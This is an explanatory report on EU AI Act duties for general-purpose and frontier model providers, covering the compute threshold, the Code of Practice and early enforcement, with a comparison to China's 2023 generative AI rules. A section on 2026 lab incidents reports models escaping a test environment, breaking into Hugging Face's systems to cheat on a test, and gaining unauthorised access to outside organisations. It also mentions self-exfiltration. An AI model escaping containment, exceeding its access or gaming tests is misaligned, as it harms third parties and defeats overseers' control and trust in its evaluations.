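# Is the EU AI Act the first law binding frontier AI developers?

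## The claim and the EU duties it rests on

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or identifying faces in a crowd. Chapter V puts duties on every company that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other companies' products. Suppliers of the most capable models have further duties. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. People who write about AI policy often describe them as the first binding rules anywhere on frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time.

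The claim circulates in several wordings, which do not all mean the same thing. Prović (2025) stated it clearly in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief published by the think tank interface on 17 July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began to apply. Prović wrote that the rules would establish the "world's first binding requirements for model documentation, safety evaluations, and systemic risk assessments". Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the providers of these models, though the brief carries a disclaimer that its views are not the Commission's.

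The European Commission makes a different claim on its question-and-answer page about the Act, which it calls "the world's first comprehensive law for AI". The Act is comprehensive in that it bans certain practices, regulates high-risk systems, requires the labelling of some artificial content and covers general-purpose models. The Commission's claim would still be true if another country had bound model developers years earlier with a narrower rule. Writers who keep "first" but drop "comprehensive" imply that the Act was also the first law to cover each part of the field, including frontier models, which does not follow from the Commission's claim.

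A stronger version of the claim is that the EU runs the first binding enforcement regime for frontier models. Prović comes close to this by also describing the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document that providers may follow to show that they meet their duties, as the first major effort to turn safety principles into "enforceable measures". But a binding enforcement regime requires a regulator with enforcement powers as well as legal duties, and the Commission did not have those powers until a year after the duties began.

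### First, law, binding, frontier developer

Whether any of these versions is true depends on four words.

Which law came first depends on the date used: the day the legislature passes the law, the day it enters into force, the day its duties apply, or the day a regulator can act on a breach. For the EU's rules on models, the last three fall in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Comparing one country's earliest date with another's latest can make almost any law appear to be first.

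The AI Act is clearly a law, since the European Parliament and the Council passed it as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It is harder to decide which other rules count as laws. Rules issued by government agencies, such as China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, count if "law" means anything that creates a legal duty, but not if it means only acts of a legislature.

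"Frontier developer" has a specific legal meaning in Californian law but not in the EU Act. The nearest European category is the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "frontier". But a law can also bind frontier developers without singling them out, if they belong to a larger group that it regulates. At its broadest, that reading includes data protection and company law, which bound these firms long before anyone spoke of frontier models. The claim therefore also needs a limit on how general a law can be and still count, and people who make the claim rarely specify one.

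A rule is binding if it creates a legal duty, even if no regulator can yet punish a breach. It is enforceable once a regulator or court can order compliance or impose a penalty. Writers on the AI Act have confused the two. The newspaper report *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025) said companies had until August 2026 "to comply", as if the duties were optional for a year. Prović made the opposite mistake, writing that the provisions would become enforceable on 2 August 2025.

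The European Commission could not enforce the obligations in their first year, because its powers began only on 2 August 2026. As its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain, that gap did not affect "the applicability of the obligations". A provider that ignored them in October 2025, for example, was breaking the law, even though the Commission could not yet act against it.

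### Articles 51 and 52: which models carry the heavier duties

Under Article 51, a model can qualify as having systemic risk in two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

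Capability is hard to measure before anyone has used a model, so the Act also uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, as a proxy. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. Under its non-binding guidelines, the Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose, and therefore covered by Chapter V, if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

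Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for classification or of learning that its model will meet it. Companies plan their computing budgets before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at it.

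When a provider notifies the European Commission, it may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept that a provider's safeguards take a model out of the category, since the category exists to require safeguards. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission may designate the model anyway. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Act's criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. Article 52 also obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

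### Two models on either side of the line

The threshold is easier to grasp with numbers in it. For some dense language models, those that use all of their parameters on every piece of text, the European Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to correct the model.

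Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported that it has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Meta published the same figure.

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, depends on which parameters are counted. The model uses a mixture-of-experts design, with 671 billion parameters in total but only 37 billion active on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion gives about 6 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The active figure is the right one, because the Commission offers its shortcut for dense models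 only, and its more general method multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, which exclude inactive parameters.

These sums cover only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative compute. The European Commission therefore wants providers to add fine-tuning and the generation of any synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the compute used for a larger "parent" model from which they distilled a smaller one. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold on its main training run alone. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed additional compute equal to about twice its main training run to reach it.

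So a developer could come close to the frontier while staying below the compute threshold. DeepSeek presented V3 as comparable to the leading closed models of its day. High-impact capabilities are in principle enough to classify a model, whatever its compute. But for a newly trained model, the duty to notify depends in practice on the compute threshold alone, so a model below it enters the category only if the Commission designates it.

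The threshold also covers too many models. Prović estimated in July 2025 that it would capture about 33 models, while the drafters of the Code of Practice had in mind 5 to 15 providers at any time. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models, but it has probably grown since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months and that the European Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission describes the threshold as under review on its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. It can change the number by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself.

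### Articles 53 to 55: what providers must do

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of every size, and most of its requirements concern documentation. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including how it was trained and tested and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office on request. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that this documentation covers the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must also give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own products, so that they understand what it can and cannot do.

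The other two duties in Article 53 concern training data. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, using a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from both documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

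Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider from outside the EU, such as an American or Chinese developer, to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. This gives the regulator someone it can reach within the EU. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Open-source models are exempt here too, unless they have systemic risk.

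All of this could apply to a fairly modest model. The claim about frontier AI rests on Article 55, which adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. In the wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must first perform "model evaluation" with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The second and broadest duty is to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these stem from the model's development, release or use. Providers must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Finally, they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

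The incident duty covers more than the phrase "serious incident" suggests. The Act's definition, written for AI systems, includes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. For models, the European Commission applies that list and adds serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies itself elsewhere.

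Two features of Articles 51 to 55 matter for any comparison with other countries. First, the articles do not require a licence. A provider must notify, assess, document and report, but it need not wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Second, the central duty is open-ended, because the Act leaves providers to work out what adequate mitigation is. Following the Code of Practice is one accepted way to show that they have done so. A company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard, once one exists, has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

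### The market as trigger

The *EU AI Act* (2024) applies these duties to a model's provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Training a powerful model is not enough by itself. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, including by download or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. The duties apply wherever the company has its offices. A firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

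The Act contains three exclusions for research. Article 2 exempts models that a developer creates and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development activity on any model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

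Read on their own, these exclusions would mean that nothing in Chapter V applies until a model is released. That is hard to reconcile with the duties to notify before training ends and to assess risks that stem from development. The European Commission's guidelines resolve this tension by treating a model's life as beginning with the main training run, and by expecting notification from companies that train "with a view to placing the model on the market". On this reading, placing the model on the market triggers the duties, but they also cover the development that came before. This reading is sensible but not settled, because the guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

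The Act may apply even to a developer that keeps its best model for itself. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) paraphrases it. Purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights, but models with systemic risk cannot use this exception. Putting into service includes a company's "own use in the Union", so a frontier developer that runs an unreleased model in a tool for its staff in the EU seems to be covered. The text does not seem to cover the same tool if it runs only in California, for staff there. Recitals also guide interpretation but do not create duties by themselves.

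The EU binds frontier developers as suppliers to its market, and its duties on how they build a model apply only if they plan to sell it there. This limits the claim about frontier developers.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendment left alone

| Date | Effect for providers of general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with no model duties yet in application |
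| 2 August 2025 | Articles 51–55 apply; the Commission can decide on classification |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The last row considerably limits the second. Every model already on sale in the EU when the duties began, including Llama 3.1 405B, had two more years to comply. The extension applies throughout a model's life, including its provider's later development of it, which the European Commission counts as part of the same model. In August 2025, the duties therefore became binding only for new models. They still affected companies with a model in training immediately, because the Commission expected those companies to notify it within two weeks if they planned to release a model with systemic risk after the duties began.

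The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not postpone these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm page, records that the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The law entered into force three days later. It takes the articles of the Act in order and goes from Article 50 straight to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The postponement concerns high-risk AI systems, whose rules now apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type. In Article 113, which sets the starting dates, the law rewrites the points on either side of the one that governs Chapter V but leaves that one in place. It also keeps the 2027 deadline for older models. Its closest change to these duties is in Article 56, on codes of practice, where it alters how the Commission and the member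 states' board assess a code.

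## The Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

Article 55 does not specify how often a provider must test its model for systemic risks, what it must test for or how much risk is too much. EU product laws usually leave details of this kind to technical standards, which take years to write, and no European standard for general-purpose models existed when the duties began to apply. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice as a stopgap. (In China, a technical standard plays a similar part.)

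The European Commission says it appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and that more than 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, academics and civil society groups. The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation.

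The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the Commission published it ten weeks late, on 10 July. This left providers about three weeks before the duties applied on 2 August. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the Commission's favourable opinion to 1 August, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion that day. To allow for the delay, the Commission promised to treat signatories that needed time to implement the Code as acting in good faith.

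### What signatories promise

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records the facts about its model that Article 53 requires it to document. In the copyright chapter, signatories commit to draw up, keep up to date and follow a copyright policy. Both chapters are for providers of general-purpose models of any size.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is much longer and concerns only models with systemic risk. A company begins by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will manage risk across all its models. The framework defines tiers of risk, states which tiers the company would accept and describes the safeguards it would need at each. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its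 models have reached so far. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The company runs lighter tests throughout a model's development, at points it has chosen in advance, such as a given amount of training compute. Before release, it must complete a full assessment:

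1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose, including some that the Code specifies for every model, and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk, using model evaluations, outside evidence such as records of past incidents, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with its own acceptance criteria.
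4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safety or security measures and starts again from the first step.

The company reports the results to the AI Office, monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests it no longer works.

The procedure is demanding, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them, and the Code calls for state-of-the-art practice, though the chapter sets no level of risk at which every developer must stop. The AI Office's ability to question a weak justification is therefore important.

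### What a signature changes in law

Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company may withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, but it can only invite signatories to sign a revised version.

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets Articles 53 and 55. This is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which in EU product law means that regulators treat a product as lawful unless they can show otherwise. The Act gives that presumption to providers that follow a harmonised European standard, but not to those that follow a code. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence does not constitute "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could accept that OpenAI, for example, had followed every measure in the Code and still find that it had breached Article 55.

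In practice, signing the Code benefits a company by changing how the European Commission supervises it. The Commission intends to concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Other providers must report what they have done instead and explain why it is enough, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares their measures with those in the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that have rejected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

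Anthropic, xAI and Meta have each made a different choice. Anthropic signed the whole Code. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign at all, arguing that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", as Euronews (2025) reported. For a new model with systemic risk on the EU market, their positions compare as follows:

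| | Anthropic | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and security | None |
| Article 53 (documentation, copyright, training data) | Bound; may rely on the Code | Bound; must show compliance by other means | Bound; must show compliance by other means |
| Article 55 (systemic risk) | Bound; may rely on the Code | Bound; may rely on the Code | Bound; must show compliance by other means |

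Both articles bind all three companies, and signing the Code affects only how each can prove that it complies. The Code is voluntary and is not a law, so a company that breaks one of the Code's commitments has not necessarily broken the Act, although it will need another way to show that it complies. The Act's duties are still mandatory. Meta did not sign the Code, but it can avoid the duties for a new model only by keeping that model off the EU market.

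### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Six are large American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European developers on the list. The other 13 are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI is listed separately because it signed only one chapter. The list is shorter than in August 2025, when Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign, but it still includes every large developer Euronews named then.

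None of the major Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on the list. They are in the same legal position as Meta for any new model they place on the EU market, but in practice a company with few staff or assets in Europe is harder to question or fine.

### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can also have the provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

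The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for one with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing to answer a request for information or answering it inaccurately.

The European Commission plans to begin with informal meetings rather than penalties. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it called its technical compliance dialogues, which it had held with providers over the previous year, its "first tool of choice". It would turn to formal powers where these meetings were not enough.

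Staffing may also hold it back. According to Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. In a July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who drafted the safety chapter recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for the whole team implementing the Act. They also urged the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which had recruited from the leading developers by paying more and hiring faster than governments usually do.

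The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the team behind that law had more staff to draw on than the AI Office, and years of experience in competition cases. The AI Office does have some outside help. As enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that a panel of 60 independent scientists would support the work and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would be its lead scientific adviser. The Commission also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, which the drafters had recommended a year earlier.

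### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the last full week of August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first letters to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported only that the letters had gone out that week.

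Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevented people, or an AI system, from stealing a model and how they monitored the use of a model after release. It also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators and what they did with safety recommendations from outsiders. Virkkunen said not every provider had received these questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some.

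The Commission sent a second set of questions, about copyright, to more than 30 AI companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The duty to publish a summary had begun a year earlier. Some of the companies may have had a good reason for not complying yet, since companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

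Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A company must answer such a request. If it doesn't, according to Euractiv, the Commission would send another, and the company would risk a fine only if it failed to answer that one too. Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers, but it goes further than the previous year's dialogues, which depended on cooperation.

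### The safety incidents and the limits of the Act

By then the Commission had more urgent matters to ask about. Stan reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in another company's software. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. In a separate incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI reported its case to the EU as a serious incident, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questioned whether the Act required it to.

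The Commission spoke more forcefully in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, because the Commission was still only asking questions at that point.

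On 14 October, Luca Bertuzzi reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, and the AI Office had judged them insufficient and then sent formal requests. It is not clear whether these were new letters or the August ones. In a speech in Dublin, also on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests on much the same topics as in August. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) noted that she named no companies.

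The Act is hard to apply to either incident because both happened during testing, before the models were on the EU market, and Article 2 exempts testing and development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell thinks that nobody who wrote the law foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

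A Commission official, speaking anonymously, conceded that "we won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, some of whose affected customers were in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell has the stronger argument on the wording of the exemption, which depends on whether the provider has released the model and does not mention where a test's effects are felt. Article 2 does withdraw the exemption from testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission has the stronger argument on the purpose of Chapter V, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a rule that applied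 only after release could do little about them. Stan's report named Sol, OpenAI's flagship, as one of the two models. If a version of Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would protect OpenAI much less, because the Commission treats later development as part of the same model's life.

Both companies signed the Code, which commits them to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the scope of the Act, so if Scannell is right, a failure of containment before release could break their commitments under the Code without breaking the law. Even then, the AI Office can ask how a company secures the models it already sells in the EU, and its answers will often cover the same security teams and test environments that handle unreleased models.

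In November, Uuk (2026) relayed a report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had sought further information from both companies. It asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fines under Chapter V, formal findings that a provider had broken the rules, or orders to restrict or withdraw a model. Some of the procedure for fines was still in draft. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the draft would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and that investigative steps could restart that period up to a limit of ten years. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including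 Stuart Russell wrote an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk's newsletter summarised in November. They urged the Commission to go beyond information requests and use model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing power and test results, since the heaviest duties still depend largely on the companies' own accounts.

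## China's 2023 Interim Measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which are binding, took effect on 15 August 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties for model providers began to apply in August 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the seven government bodies whose heads are named in the official text (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023). The others included the ministries responsible for science, industry and policing.

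### Whom the Measures cover

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated in AGORA, apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (Article 2). They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

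The exemption was a late addition. The CAC's April 2023 draft named both the development and the use of generative AI products, according to the law firm Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023). Three of the firm's lawyers, 段, 蔡 and 金, wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the change greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. It also reassured businesses that wanted to use generative AI internally.

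Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer these services, including through an API. Alibaba, for example, can be a provider when another company's app calls Alibaba's model. But Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public, and the text leaves unclear whether an API sold only to businesses meets that condition.

Services from outside mainland China face a different sanction. If one breaks the rules, under Article 20 the CAC notifies other agencies so that they can take "technical measures" against it, which in practice usually means blocking it.

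### Duties from pre-training to output

Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and may not generate material that Chinese law prohibits, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, advocacy of terrorism, or false and harmful information. They must also take steps to prevent discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and train the model.

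Article 7 directly regulates pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, and the later training that refines it. A provider must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. It must also work to make its training data more accurate, objective and diverse. Where people label training data by hand, Article 8 requires the provider to write clear rules for them, train them and spot-check their work. Separately, Article 12 requires providers to label generated images and video.

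Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating it, remove it, report to the regulator and correct the model through further training, so filtering the chatbot's answers would not be enough. Under Article 19, the provider must explain to inspectors, on request, where its training data came from, how it labelled the data and how its algorithms work. This resembles the EU duty to give the AI Office technical documentation.

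For penalties, Article 21 refers to existing statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. Where those statutes don't cover a breach, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order it to correct the breach. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), the draft also set its own fines and let regulators end a service altogether, but the final text dropped both.

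### One chatbot, from training data to release

Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), by two other lawyers at Han Kun, calls these steps the core regulatory requirements for such products.

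The Measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, set out the method in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The national standard that followed, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek also helped draft the second.

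Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to train its own language model and open a chatbot to the public. Before it collects data from any source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not use that source. After collection, it checks again, filters the remaining data and records where they came from. If it uses human labellers, one person labels the data and another reviews the work.

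The company then prepares its tests. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords and writes at least 2,000 questions designed to expose 31 listed risks. It also writes two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the chatbot should refuse to answer and one that it should not. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject. The main tests are these:

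| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with keywords and software | 10% of the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
| Chatbot's answers, by each checking method | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
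| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A chatbot can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It may answer at most 15 of 300 questions that it should refuse. The pass rates are the same in both documents, but the 2025 standard applies the training-data tests separately to each medium. A company that trains on text and images has people check at least 4,000 items of each.

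The company can run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. Under the 2024 document, at least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house report. The company then files through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national CAC completes the process. Once the chatbot is public, the company must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). An app that only calls a model already on file can take the simpler route of registering with the local office.

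In practice, companies have treated filing as a condition for opening to the public, although a filing is formally not a licence and Article 17 does not state that it must come before release. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after the government had cleared it. A provider in the EU does not need to wait for similar clearance from the Commission.

After release, the company must assign staff to monitor the chatbot's output and have a procedure for reassessing the model after any important update.

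### Whether the standards bind

Neither document is law. *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers*, a page by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes TC260-003 as a reference for companies and regulators. TC260-003 uses "should" to mark recommendations, and that word appears in its sentence about using its tests for a filing. A company that departs from a provision can also explain why and show that its own method is equally safe.

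The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks it as a recommended standard, and the standards catalogue page *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists it as one. Most of the standard's pass rates are in an appendix "for reference". The main text requires a 90% pass rate for generated content, but the standard itself is voluntary.

These tests still matter in practice because the regulator decides whether to complete a filing. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, wrote that the 2024 document set a clear standard for the assessment required by Article 17. As with the EU's Code of Practice, binding rules create the duty and a non-binding document describes how to meet it.

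### Filings and penalties

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, the Cyberspace Administration of China announced. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the earlier totals:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
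|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The totals count services, not developers, and most of these services are unlikely to come from companies near the frontier. But the totals show that thousands of product teams have had to deal with the rules.

Regulators have also punished companies. Feng's *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that the CAC and local authorities had penalised several website operators in the first half of 2024. Regulators in Chongqing later penalised four AI providers under the generative AI rules and the Cybersecurity Law, according to MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations*. Another case in the city involved a platform whose chat function had generated prohibited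 material, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025). The cases are good evidence that China enforces its rules on generative AI, but these look like small operators, so the cases do not show how a regulator would treat a company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

### The deep synthesis rules came first

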